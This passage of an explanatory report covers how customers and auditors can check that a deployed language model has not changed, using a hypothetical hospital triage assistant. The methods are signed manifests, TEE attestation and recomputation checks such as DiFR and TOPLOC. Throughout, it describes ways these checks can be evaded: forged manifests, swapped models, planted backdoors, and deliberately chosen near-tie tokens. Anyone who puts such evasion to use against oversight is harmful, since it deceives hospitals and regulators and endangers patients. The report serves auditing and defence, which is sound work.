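A published prompt lets readers see what changed and judge it for themselves, which a hash does not. For example, a nurse could recognise a new line about avoiding needless emergency ratings. However, publication also helps people who want to get around the provider's instructions. The published text may be incomplete, since a server often inserts the date, saved memory and details about the user before it sends the prompt to the model. The published text also covers only the developer's own products, and a software company that builds a triage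 assistant on Claude may keep its prompt secret.

### What a signed manifest cannot prove

A signed manifest proves what the provider recorded, but not what is running. On 1 June the provider could publish an accurate manifest of the approved system in a log with honest witnesses, then send the man's notes to a cheaper model, and every hash, signature and log proof would still be valid.

In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif observes that Sigstore signs stored model files but not the models' outputs. Sharif also states in the draft, which is not an adopted standard, that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a specific model version and its training data. Such a signature would give the hospital a record of the model version and training data behind the disputed rating. The hospital would still have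 to rely on the provider's honesty unless the signing key were tied to hardware that reports what it has loaded.

A manifest is still useful when the provider is honest but careless, because it lets people trace an accidental change to one component. It also has some value against a dishonest provider, which cannot deny signing a false manifest if an employee later reveals that the servers ran something else.

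Someone who steals the provider's signing key can sign a manifest for altered weights, and the hospital's software will accept it. The provider can revoke the key after it discovers the theft, but it then has to separate genuine signatures from forged ones. Independent timestamps help by showing which signatures were made before the theft and can still be trusted. If verifiers accept only manifests that appear in a public log, the thief must publish the forgery there, and a provider that monitors the log will see a signature it did not make. Sigstore reduces the risk of key theft by using temporary keys, but someone who takes over the signer's account can obtain a new one.

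An insider with permission to sign can misuse it without stealing anything. The provider can reduce this risk by requiring signatures from two people in different departments.

The baseline may also come too late. If the provider signed its first manifest on 1 May, a match on 1 June would not show whether the system had changed since the board approved it on 1 March. Even an early baseline would not reveal a backdoor planted during training, because the files would already contain it when they were first hashed. The board should obtain the manifest on the day of its tests, together with the provider's signed confirmation that the tests ran on that configuration. If the board tested a "latest" alias and recorded only that name, it could not establish afterwards which model it had approved.

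Omitted components are harder to spot than altered ones. A manifest that listed only the main weights would have missed the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5. The hospital can reduce this problem by supplying a fixed form with an entry for every part of the configuration. The provider then has to write "no adapter" or "no steering vector" where there is none, so it cannot mislead the hospital just by leaving something out, though it can still lie.

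### When a change requires a new assessment

Any edit to the system prompt changes its hash, whether the edit corrects a spelling mistake or reverses the prompt's meaning, so lawmakers need another way to identify the changes that matter. The European Union's AI Act (2024) uses the term "substantial modification". This is a change, made after a system is on the market or in use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

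The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, substantially modifying the triage assistant will require a new conformity assessment. If the hospital makes the modification itself, it takes on the provider's legal duties. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act exempts changes that the provider specified in the original assessment.

This definition depends on what a change does, not on which file changed. A system prompt that sends more patients with chest pain to the waiting room could count as a substantial modification even if the hash of the weights still matches. Saving the same weights in a new file format would change the hash but would not count. Similarly, under American rules, a medical device manufacturer generally needs a new review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but the Food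 and Drug Administration can authorise a plan for specified changes in advance.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy document addressed mainly to the American government, proposes separate rules for the largest AI developers. A developer would have to publish a new system card when it released a model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones in any of four areas of catastrophic risk, such as biological weapons. It would also have to publish one for a model with materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. It would have 15 days to report any unauthorised, deliberate and malicious modification of a model's weights. This last rule covers only weights, so it would not have applied to the edit to Grok's system prompt. None of these rules would require a new assessment of a triage assistant that had merely become worse at recognising a heart attack.

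## Hardware attestation

A signed manifest requires trust in what the provider says its servers run. Remote attestation reduces the need for that trust by providing a report from the server's hardware. The processor records which software the server loaded, and the hardware signs the record with a key that the provider cannot read. If the triage assistant had run on such a server, the hospital could have asked for evidence about the machine that rated the man with chest pain.

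### From loading to a signed report

On an ordinary server, an administrator can read and change anything in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the machine that the processor closes to all other software, including the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that divides one computer into several virtual machines). According to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written software, but newer ones, called confidential virtual machines, can run ordinary programs. Intel and AMD build support for them into server processors. NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor can work as part of one, which makes it practical to run a language model inside.

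Suppose the provider runs the triage assistant in a confidential virtual machine. Attestation then takes seven steps:

1. The processor isolates the TEE's memory from the rest of the machine.
2. As the provider's software loads, the processor computes a hash of it, called the measurement. That software then hashes the weights, the system prompt and any other files it reads.
3. The hospital's software sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
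4. The hardware produces a report containing the measurement, the other hashes and the nonce, and signs it.
5. The hospital checks the signature. A chain of certificates links the signing key to the chip maker, whose public key the hospital already has.
6. The hospital compares the measurement and the hashes with the values it expects, such as those in the provider's manifest.
7. The hospital checks that the report also contains the public key that protects its connection to the server. Only then does it send the patient's notes.

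Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the core of such a report as

σ = Sign<sub>*sk*</sub>(Hash(*code*), *nonce*),

where *sk* is the secret key held by the hardware. Because the nonce is new each time, the provider cannot save a report in March and present it again in June.

The processor measures only the software. It signs any other hashes the software supplies, so the hash of the weights is credible only if the program that computed it is known to compute it correctly. If the provider installed a program that always returned the March hash, the entry for the weights would match, but the measurement of the software would not. The graphics processor needs its own report, which the software in the TEE obtains and includes with the rest.

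The seventh step prevents a dishonest provider from handling the nurse's conversation on an ordinary server while passing on a genuine report from an approved one. When the report contains the connection's public key, only the attested machine can decrypt what the hospital sends. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to gateways, services through which customers reach several model providers. A gateway receives every message in plain text and can alter it. In the paper's system, AEGIS, the customer's software sends no message until it has verified the gateway's report and key. The protected relay adds about 6 milliseconds to each request. AEGIS attests only the gateway, and the researchers assume that the model provider behind it is honest.

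Software for attested connections has become easier to get. Hazy Research found no ready-made code for the private chat between a laptop and a model on an H100 described in *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), so the team had to write its own protocol. Google Cloud now distributes two components that set up such a connection, one for the customer's application and one for the inference server.

### Two reports for the triage assistant

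In this hypothetical, the hospital has requested a report with each rating since March and kept every report. The table compares the report from the board's tests with the one for the man with chest pain, with hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry in the report | 1 March | 1 June | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | 5f20 | c81b | Each matches the number that the hospital sent |
| Serving software | 7a1e | 9c44 | Changed |
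| Graphics processor firmware | 20d7 | 20d7 | Same |
| Weights | b302 | b302 | Same |
| System prompt | 44d9 | e017 | Changed |
| Patient's notes | 8e6a | 13f5 | Different patients |
| Answer | d190 | 6b2c | Different ratings |

The hospital can see that the weights are the same and that the serving software and the prompt have changed. It needs no outside reference for this because it is comparing the system with its own earlier state, but it needs the provider's help to interpret the changes. The provider might show that the new serving software contains only a security update, and it could open its commitment to the June prompt so that the board could read the added line about avoiding needless emergency ratings.

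The hospital has to collect the evidence when the assistant answers, but someone can check it later. In *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), one party requests the report and another may verify it, so a regulator could examine the nurse's saved report months afterwards.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar record for public agencies that use language models to help score grant applications. For each application, the agency would keep a signed and dated bundle that links the submission, the model, the scoring rules and the result. An appeals board could then confirm that the agency used the declared model and rules, without giving applicants information that would help them game the scoring.

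The bundle holds one hash of the application file as submitted and another of the cleaned text that the model read. The agency needs both because it removes hidden text, which an applicant might use to give the model instructions. A hospital would need both because the provider's software might shorten the nurse's notes. If it dropped the words "pain in left arm", the model could give a bad rating even though no part of its configuration had changed.

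### Working systems and their costs

Chantasantitam and colleagues built PAL\*M on a server with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. Its report on a conversation contains hashes of the weights, the tokenizer, the latest question and answer, and the session so far. The researchers timed three small public models on a single question and on a session of 50 questions. They ran all the tests inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so the differences in time reflect only what PAL\*M adds.

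| Model | One question, without PAL\*M | One question, with PAL\*M | 50 questions, without PAL\*M | 50 questions, with PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 227.0 s | 256.2 s |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.1 s | 40.6 s | 471.2 s | 489.7 s |
| Phi-4-Mini | 13.4 s | 29.9 s | 232.7 s | 249.4 s |

For each model, PAL\*M adds almost the same amount of time to a session whether it has one question or fifty. Nearly all of that time is spent hashing, mostly of the weights, and the hardware produces its reports in about a second or less. For Llama-3.1-8B, this triples the time for a single answer but lengthens a fifty-question session by only 13 per cent. A nurse could not wait half a minute for a hash before every rating, so a practical system has to hash the weights in advance.

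The Trusted Model Environment of Duddu and He does this. They designed it to let several parties put questions to private data without exposing the data, but its records come close to what the nurse needs. For each answer, the software in the TEE signs

σ<sub>inf</sub> = Sign<sub>*sk*</sub>(Hash(π, σ<sub>in</sub>, σ<sub>M</sub>, *output*), *nonce*),

where π is the system prompt, σ<sub>in</sub> a signed record of the input and σ<sub>M</sub> a signed record of the weights. The formula ties one output to one prompt, one input and one model. If the provider claimed afterwards that the chest-pain rating had come from the March prompt, the hash would not match.

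The software hashes the weights once, at startup, which took about 58 to 65 seconds for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. After that, hardware attestation added between 0.02 and 0.18 per cent to the running time. Duddu and He also tested a method with less overhead. The hardware attests once to a signing key that never leaves the trusted execution environment, and the software signs each later record with that key.

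These figures exclude the overhead of the TEE itself. Duddu and He cite earlier benchmarks that put it below 7 per cent. Slides from Nutanix, a company that sells cloud software, give the same range for large models in steady use but 45 to 70 per cent for work that involves a lot of loading. A vendor's slides are weak evidence, but the gap is plausible because the hardware encrypts everything that passes between the main processor and the graphics processor.

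PAL\*M can also attest events before a model goes into service. When the hospital's board ran its tests in March, a report could have tied the scores to the hashes of the model and the test questions. Producing such a report for a standard set of multiple-choice questions took 0.9 to 2.5 per cent of the total time when the questions were held in memory. If the provider later quantized the model to save money, the hash of the weights would change, but another report could show that the new file came from the approved one by a stated method. The board would still have to test whether the quantized model rates patients as well as the approved one.

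Some systems attest only the safeguard around a model. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that developers may advertise a safety filter without running it. The developer places a public filter program in a TEE on Amazon's cloud and then loads a private agent, a program that lets a language model use tools. Each report shows that the answer passed through the filter. The researchers altered the filter's code in 10 trials, the reports in 100 and the answers in another 100, and verification caught every change.

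The filter and the agent ran 25 to 38 per cent slower inside the TEE than outside it, and each report took about a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one that could run the agent unprotected, mainly because the TEE needed far more memory.

The hardware does not measure the private agent, and the language model runs on another company's servers. A developer could therefore rewrite the agent's system prompt between sessions, and the proof would still be valid. The filter may also work poorly. The one Jin and colleagues used caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe examples in their test, and they warn developers not to advertise proof that a filter ran as proof of safety.

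On phones and other small devices, the TEE is usually too small for a language model. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, put the typical protected memory of an Arm device at 10 to 32 megabytes. Their system runs the model outside the TEE. Before sale, the manufacturer slightly adjusts the model's layers so that their responses to secret inputs encode a signature, known as a watermark. After every 100 tokens, software in an enlarged TEE copies a few randomly chosen layers and checks their watermarks. If a check fails, the device stops the model.

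This raised the time per token by 8.3 to 9.3 per cent on average and energy use by 7.0 to 7.3 per cent. Running the whole model inside the TEE piece by piece added 473 to 626 per cent to the time. The saving comes from checking only a sample. If an attacker alters *t* of *L* layers and the device checks *k* layers in each of *r* rounds, the probability that the attacker escapes is

*P* = [C(*L* − *t*, *k*) / C(*L*, *k*)]<sup>*r*</sup>,

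where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Zhang and colleagues take a model with 36 layers, of which the attacker alters four and the device checks four at a time. The attacker escapes a single round with a probability of 61 per cent, but ten rounds, or 1,000 tokens, with a probability of only 0.7 per cent. If the attacker alters just one layer, the chance of escaping ten rounds rises to 31 per cent. A triage rating might be short enough to get one round or none.

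AttestLLM protects manufacturers against resellers who swap the model, and it assumes the device's operating system can be trusted. A pass shows that the manufacturer authorised the model. The owner could not tell from a pass whether the manufacturer had replaced last month's model with another that carries a valid watermark.

### Attested services from companies

Companies mostly present attested inference as a way to keep data private, but the measurements it relies on can also show whether the software has changed. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests that need a larger model than an iPhone can run. Apple records the measurements of its server software in a public append-only log, and the phone sends a request only to servers whose attested software appears there. Apple can still update the software, but it must log the new version publicly before phones will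 send requests to it. Apple also makes the chips, so its attestation offers less assurance to a user who does not trust Apple than an outside manufacturer's would.

Microsoft's confidential inference service runs a language model in a confidential virtual machine. According to Bicakci, its publicly verifiable policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. A customer who saved each version of such a policy would have a record of approved changes to all three.

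The AI company Cohere sells a similar product, described in its *Confidential Computing Primer*. Before the customer sends any data, an outside service called Intel Trust Authority checks the hardware's evidence and confirms that the encryption key belongs to the environment. Cohere describes the service as independent. It is independent of Cohere, but if the server has an Intel processor, the customer relies on Intel both to produce the evidence and to check it.

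Anthropic worked on a design for confidential inference with the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. Their *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out principles and security risks for this approach. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* and Irregular both describe the work as a way to protect model weights and users' data. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes an open system for private inference on ordinary TEEs, calls Anthropic's design high-level.

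Neither purpose requires Anthropic to show a customer that today's Claude is the same as last week's. Protecting weights from theft still gives a company its own reason to install the necessary hardware, and it could then offer this proof at little extra cost. A LessWrong post, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027 at about 70 per cent.

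### How a matching report can mislead

Attestation identifies code but does not show that it is harmless, as Xie and colleagues stress. If the provider had built a hidden safeguard like the one in Claude Fable 5 into its serving software before March, every report from March to June would match. To rule this out, somebody has to read the source code. AEGIS makes that feasible by keeping its protected part to 851 lines. In a trial, the researchers planted ten faults in it; one AI coding assistant found eight and another found all ten. The software that serves a large model is much longer, and nobody can find a backdoor in the weights by reading them.

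Reading the source code helps only if the measured program was built from that code. Small differences in tools or settings when compiling the code can change the resulting file and therefore its hash. With a reproducible build, anyone who starts from the same source gets the same file, bit for bit, so an auditor can compute the expected measurement independently. Without one, the hospital can still see that the March and June measurements match, but it has to take the provider's word for which source code they correspond to.

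A measurement taken at loading may also miss what happens later. For the self-updating models in *In-Cell Learning*, a hash from startup soon goes out of date. Software can fetch a new prompt or drug database after the processor has measured the software. Someone who controls the disk can swap a file after the software hashes it but before the software uses it. PAL\*M deals with this for datasets too large to hold in memory by hashing each record as it reads it. A hospital should therefore ask when the software takes each hash, and what it can load or send elsewhere afterwards.

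A TEE can encrypt an assistant's saved notes before storing them on the provider's disk, so that nobody can read or edit them. But the provider could still return last month's notes in place of yesterday's. The old notes are genuine and would decrypt correctly, so the TEE needs a separate record of which version is the latest. Xie and colleagues identify this kind of rollback as a general limit of TEEs that store data between runs.

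Attestation moves trust from the provider to the chip maker. The hospital has to trust that the manufacturer designed the isolation correctly and kept its signing keys safe. With Amazon's TEE, which Jin and colleagues used, the hospital has to trust the cloud company. A hospital may reasonably prefer attestation to trusting the provider, since a chip maker has little to gain from a change to a triage prompt, but a government may not if it suspects another country's chips or cloud companies. Proofs that need no trusted chip exist, but they require far more computation.

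The hardware's protection can also fail against someone with physical access to it. In 2025, academic researchers published physical attacks that undermined attestation on widely used Intel and AMD processors. Both companies replied that their products were not designed to protect against such attacks. PAL\*M and AEGIS also exclude physical attacks from their security claims. This matters more when the provider owns the building, because the person with access to the server may work for the company the hospital wants to check. A provider that rents its servers from a cloud company would usually need help from that company's staff to carry out a physical attack.

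Participants at *AViD Workshop 2026* discussed enclosures that prevent or record tampering, and sensors that measure a data centre's power use from outside. They thought attestation alone would probably not be enough against a state that controls the data centre. The existing hardware is much better suited to a hospital worried about a careless update or a cost-cutting provider.

### Frontier models

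PAL\*M and the Trusted Model Environment were each tested on a single H100 with 94 gigabytes of memory, and the largest language model in either test had about 9 billion parameters. A model with a trillion parameters stored in a 16-bit format takes up 2 terabytes, so its weights would need 22 of these processors, before counting the memory needed for conversations. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that current confidential computing is typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights occupy several terabytes.

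Besides memory, the links between processors are a difficulty, because a model spread over several graphics processors sends intermediate results across them. The Nutanix slides list the direct links between H100 processors as unprotected, so someone who controls those links might read or alter the results even if each processor passed its own check. NVIDIA advertises protection for these links in its newer Blackwell generation. The verifier would still need a report from every processor and evidence that those same processors handled the nurse's request together.

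Duddu and He are more optimistic. They call scaling to larger models straightforward because newer processors have more memory and several could be connected, but they did not test this. Their low attestation overhead may well carry over, because signing a record takes about as long for a large model as for a small one. Hashing takes longer as the weights grow, but different machines can hash different parts at once. It is still unclear whether the whole group of processors can be isolated and identified as one system without losing too much speed.

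A hospital that wants an attested triage assistant today could choose a model small enough for one graphics processor and run it in a confidential virtual machine. If it needs a frontier model, it may be able to attest the gateway and filters around the model, but the weights behind the provider's interface would remain unverified. The choice then depends on the hospital's own tests, because a valid attestation report on every answer would not make up for a small model missing more heart attacks.

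## Re-running logged requests

If a provider cannot attest its weights, an auditor can still check them by repeating the calculation. This is called recomputation and takes five steps:

1. For each request, the provider logs the full input, the random seed, the output and the configuration it used.
2. The provider immediately sends the hospital a hash of the log entry, so that any later edit would show.
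3. The auditor draws a random sample of entries that the provider could not have predicted.
4. The auditor loads the baseline weights on trusted equipment, checks their hash and runs the sampled requests again.
5. The auditor compares the new results with the log.

The second run is usually faster than the first. A model writes an answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The auditor already has the whole answer, so they can process all the tokens at once and compute the model's prediction at each position. *DiFR* reports that this handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generation. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on text generated by untrusted computers, reports checks up to 100 times faster than generation. Its contributors are rewarded for valid work and penalized for invalid work, and they cannot tell which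 answers will be checked.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, gives the probability of catching at least one false log entry as

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>,

where *p* is the share of entries that are false and *k* is the number sampled. The size of the service makes almost no difference. If one entry in 1,000 is false, a sample of 3,200 will include at least one with a probability of 96 per cent. This assumes that the false entries are scattered at random, but Cankaya's 3,200 requests come from 50 batches of 64. If the provider swapped the model for whole batches at a time, the sample would be worth only 50 independent draws, and the probability would fall to about 5 per cent.

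The auditor can answer the nurse's question without sampling, by re-running the request about the man with chest pain. Running it with the configuration the provider declared for 1 June tests whether the log is true, and running it with the March configuration tests whether the earlier system would have given him the same rating. If the March version puts him at level 2 and the June version at level 4, the auditor can restore the old components one at a time. If restoring the old system prompt returns the rating to level 2, the new line about avoiding needless emergency ratings probably caused the change. If the assistant picks its tokens at random, the auditor must run each version with many seeds and compare how often each rating appears.

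### Who can run the check

Re-running logged requests requires the model's weights, so customers can check models with public weights this way, but not Claude or GPT-6. The provider of a closed model can check its own servers or let an auditor or regulator use a trusted machine on its premises. Customers without the weights have to rely on statistical tests of the answers or on cryptographic proofs from the provider.

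The auditor also needs everything the model read, including the system prompt, the saved notes and any results from the drug database. A single missing line changes the calculation. For the triage assistant, this material includes patients' medical details, so the hospital needs a legal basis for sharing it.

A matching rating alone is weak evidence, because many different models would choose the same level out of five. The auditor learns more by comparing a longer explanation from the assistant, and more still by comparing the model's intermediate numbers, if the provider logged some of them.

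### Why an honest re-run can differ

As the earlier BF16 example showed, the order of addition can change a rounded sum. Suppose a simpler machine keeps three significant digits and drops the rest. It adds 1230, 6, 6 and 6, whose exact sum is 1248.

| State of the server | How it adds the numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Busy: one core handles the whole sum | 1230 + 6 = 1236, stored as 1230. The same happens with each remaining 6. | 1230 |
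| Quiet: two cores share the sum | The first core adds 1230 and 6 and stores 1230. The second adds 6 and 6 to get 12. Together they make 1242, stored as 1240. | 1240 |

A graphics processor has many cores. When a server handles a large batch of requests, it can keep every core busy by giving each one separate sums. With a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores, which changes the order of addition.

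*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, showed that a language model's answers to the same request usually vary because the server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on the number of other customers. Repeating the same multiplication on the same processor gives the same bits every time, but changing the batch size can change the result. Programmers often blame cores that finish in an unpredictable order, which is rarely the cause in language models. The lab sent one question to a large model 1,000 times, with the software always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

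Some differences affect the substance of an answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that a change in server load alone altered a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. A re-run on an unaltered model might likewise give a few patients a different triage level.

The type of processor also affects the results. On NVIDIA's A100, the circuits for matrix multiplication add eight products at a time to a running total, and other generations group them differently. Cankaya found that A100s at two hosting companies gave identical results, so individual chips of the same type do not seem to differ. But switching between two versions of NVIDIA's software changed a model's intermediate numbers by 1 to 5 per cent.

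Cankaya also ranked the sources of difference by size. The number format had the largest effect, followed by the software for attention (the operation that relates each token to earlier ones) and the type of processor. Batch size had one of the smallest effects. This ranking helps the auditor because quantization tends to change the numbers more than a busy server does.

### Fixing the order of addition

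A provider can use batch-invariant kernels to make its servers add numbers in the same order however busy they are. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor, and a batch-invariant kernel gives a request the same result whatever the size of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers to its question with such kernels.

The kernels, which the lab had made little effort to optimise, were slower. Matrix multiplication lost about 20 per cent of its speed, and a test server took 42 seconds instead of 26 to answer 1,000 requests. *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes a different route to repeatable output, measured one batch-invariant kernel at 63 per cent below the speed of NVIDIA's standard version. It also found that a single request for repeatable output cut the throughput of its batch by 56 per cent, because the server had to use the slow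 kernels for every request in the batch.

Later work suggests that providers can avoid most of this overhead. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its own model, describes batch-invariant kernels with "minimal" overhead, and calls the overhead "negligible" while the model writes its answer. DeepSeek uses two attention kernels that add the numbers in the same order. One keeps each request on a single part of the processor, and the other spreads a request over several parts that would otherwise be idle.

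DeepSeek's claim concerns its own software, but measurements by Xin and colleagues make it plausible. They tested two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, whose built-in modes for repeatable output take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal operation. Their own system, Detent, takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the few values through which the batch affects which kernel is used. The provider has to tune these values to its traffic, and generation can take about four times as long if they were tuned for another kind of traffic.

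### Reproducing the rounding in software

Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), leaves the server's kernels alone and records what determined the order of addition. The log needs five items:

- the type of processor
- the exact weights, in the number format that the provider served
- the way the provider divided the model among processors
- the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
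- the batch size at each step of the calculation

When these were fixed, unmodified serving software gave bit-for-bit identical output on repeated runs, except with some integer-quantized models whose kernels added results from different cores in whatever order the cores finished.

An auditor with this information can repeat the calculation on the same type of hardware. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and predicts the graphics processor's result by imitating each of its rounding steps. NVIDIA's chips use built-in tables to approximate functions such as exponentials, so Cankaya tried every possible input to one of these functions and saved the outputs in a 4-gigabyte table.

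The program reproduced a full calculation by Qwen3-4B, a small public model. In a detailed test of one attention block with 4,000 tokens of input, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. It also matched the model's other main type of block on four types of NVIDIA processor. The method is slow, but an auditor only needs it for a sample. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests a day would take about three large server processors without the overhead of imitating the rounding, and at least ten times as many with it.

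The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Most frontier models work this way. Cankaya inspected the code of one and found no kind of arithmetic that the program doesn't already handle. The program also cannot imitate the proprietary NVIDIA kernels that the H100 sometimes uses for inputs of fewer than 250 tokens.

An exact comparison can reveal that the provider reported the wrong software version or batch size, because a different version or batch size usually changes the rounding errors and therefore the bits. It can't catch every such error, because some neighbouring batch sizes and minor software updates give identical results.

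A common objection is that exact replay would force the provider to freeze its whole software stack. *DiFR* accepts that exact comparison works when the model, software and hardware are fixed, but notes that real services mix processor types and use custom kernels, so it expects auditors will still need statistical comparisons. Cankaya replies that most of the relevant factors stay constant while a server is running, so the provider can simply record them. Only the batch size changes from step to step, and recording it takes one integer per step.

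This answer works well for a cooperative provider, which can update its software whenever it likes if it logs and keeps each version. But the auditor must then be able to run every old version or imitate its kernels. To re-run the board's March tests in December, for example, the auditor would need the March software. The answer also doesn't help a customer who wants to check a public model on a host that discloses nothing about its software.

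### Token-DiFR

When exact replay is impossible, the auditor can accept small differences from rounding and look for differences that rounding is unlikely to explain. *DiFR* (divergence from reference) offers two ways to do this. One of them, Token-DiFR, needs only the logged tokens and the random seed.

The model gives each candidate token a score. The server adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. Because the seed determines the noise, an auditor with the same seed can add the same noise and see which token should have won. The margin for the logged token *t*\* is

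δ = [ℓ(*t̂*) + *T* · *g*(*t̂*)] − [ℓ(*t*\*) + *T* · *g*(*t*\*)],

where *t̂* is the token that wins in the auditor's run, ℓ is the score, *g* is the noise and *T* is the temperature. Suppose the triage assistant is about to write a rating, the temperature is 1 and the auditor's run gives these numbers:

| Candidate rating | Score | Noise | Total | Margin if the log contains this rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
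| Level 2 | 4.61 | 0.81 | 5.42 | 0 |
| Level 3 | 5.30 | 0.10 | 5.40 | 0.02 |
| Level 4 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 3.02 |

Rounding could easily explain a logged level of 3, but it is a poor explanation for level 4. Unaltered systems occasionally produce large margins too, so the auditor caps extreme values, averages the margins over many tokens and compares the result with averages from unaltered runs.

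The researchers tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. When the provider was honest, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens, with a detection score above 0.999, where 1 means perfect separation from honest runs and 0.5 means guessing. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, in which the server stored its working memory of the conversation in 8 bits instead of 16. A hospital could use Token-DiFR to check a day's ratings, but one short rating would rarely contain enough tokens.

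A simpler test measures only how probable the logged tokens are. A dishonest provider can pass it with a quantized model by adjusting the temperature until the average probability looks right. Token-DiFR still detected this manipulation because the shared noise leaves the provider little choice of tokens.

Customers of a public model don't need the seed if they request a temperature of 0, which removes the noise. But a dishonest provider could serve the full model only for requests at that temperature.

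### Activation-DiFR and TOPLOC

Activation-DiFR compares the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Each token produces a list of several thousand activations, which is too long to send every time, so the provider compresses it to, for example, eight numbers. Each is a weighted sum of the whole list, with weights generated from a random seed that the provider and auditor share. The auditor computes its own eight numbers in the same way and measures the distance between the two sets. Random compression of this kind approximately preserves distances (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma), so a large difference between the full lists is likely to remain visible.

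Activations are more informative than tokens because they can differ even when the chosen token is the same. *DiFR* reports near-perfect detection of 4-bit quantization from two tokens, although detection took about four on the 30-billion-parameter model. The auditor does not need the seed that the server used to pick tokens, but the provider has to modify its software to save the compressed activations.

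Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, had already proposed a check on activations. At every 32nd token, the provider records the 128 largest values from the model's last layer, because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones. The provider then encodes them as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth the size of the full activations. The auditor recomputes the values and rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its scale, or if the remaining digits differ too much.

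In honest runs on various processors and attention software, at most 28 exponents differed. When the researchers secretly added an instruction to praise tacos in every answer, at least 67 differed. The auditor can detect a hidden prompt like this because the re-run uses only the declared prompt. TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or number format in the main experiments. However, Ong and colleagues warn that 8-bit number formats leave only a small margin, and that minor prompt edits and slight further training are much harder to detect.

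*DiFR* reports that Activation-DiFR matches the accuracy of earlier methods with 25 to 75 per cent less data. In the paper's hardest test, with different processors on the two sides and an 8-bit working memory, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC. The comparison comes from the team that designed Activation-DiFR.

Neither method shows that the model wrote the answer. A dishonest provider could write any rating it liked, run the correct model over the text and send perfect fingerprints. *DiFR* argues that a provider trying to save money would gain nothing, since it would have to run the full model anyway. But Ong and colleagues point out that a cheap model could write the answer and the full model could just read it, which is several times faster than writing it. And the expense would not deter someone willing to pay anything to change the hospital's ratings.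 For critical uses, *DiFR* recommends combining Activation-DiFR with Token-DiFR, which checks how the provider picked the tokens.

### What a tolerance leaves unexplained

If 98 per cent of tokens match in an honest run, about ten tokens in a 500-token answer may differ for innocent reasons. A dishonest provider could choose some of those tokens deliberately. Cankaya notes that statistical checks can limit how much information someone could hide in such choices but cannot reduce it to zero.

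A few changed tokens can matter in triage. In the example above, the totals for levels 2 and 3 differ by 0.02, so the auditor would accept either rating. A provider that always settled near-ties in favour of the less urgent level could delay many patients and still keep its average margin low. The auditor could look for this by counting the mismatches in each direction, because rounding should make ratings more urgent about as often as it makes them less urgent.

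The tolerance also has to be wider when the provider and the auditor use different hardware. When the honest baseline included several types of hardware, Token-DiFR's average margin could not reliably reveal two small changes to the 30-billion-parameter model: a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, and a simulated fault that replaced 1 per cent of tokens with a random choice between the two most probable. Both became detectable within a few thousand tokens when the auditor used the same hardware as the provider, or when the test used statistics that give more weight to rare large deviations.

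One honest implementation of the same model differed from the others about as much as the version with 8-bit working memory did, so the researchers left that implementation out of their main baseline. The hospital's board would have to decide before the check whether such an implementation counts as the same system, since there is no formula for this. Otherwise, the provider could argue afterwards that any difference was harmless.

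### Anthropic's production prototype

In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of this kind of verification. The prototype works on the company's live service and confirms that a particular set of weights produced the outputs. While developing it, Anthropic began signing all of its internal token traffic. Through these signatures, Anthropic has found one integrity glitch, which it describes as extremely rare and benign.

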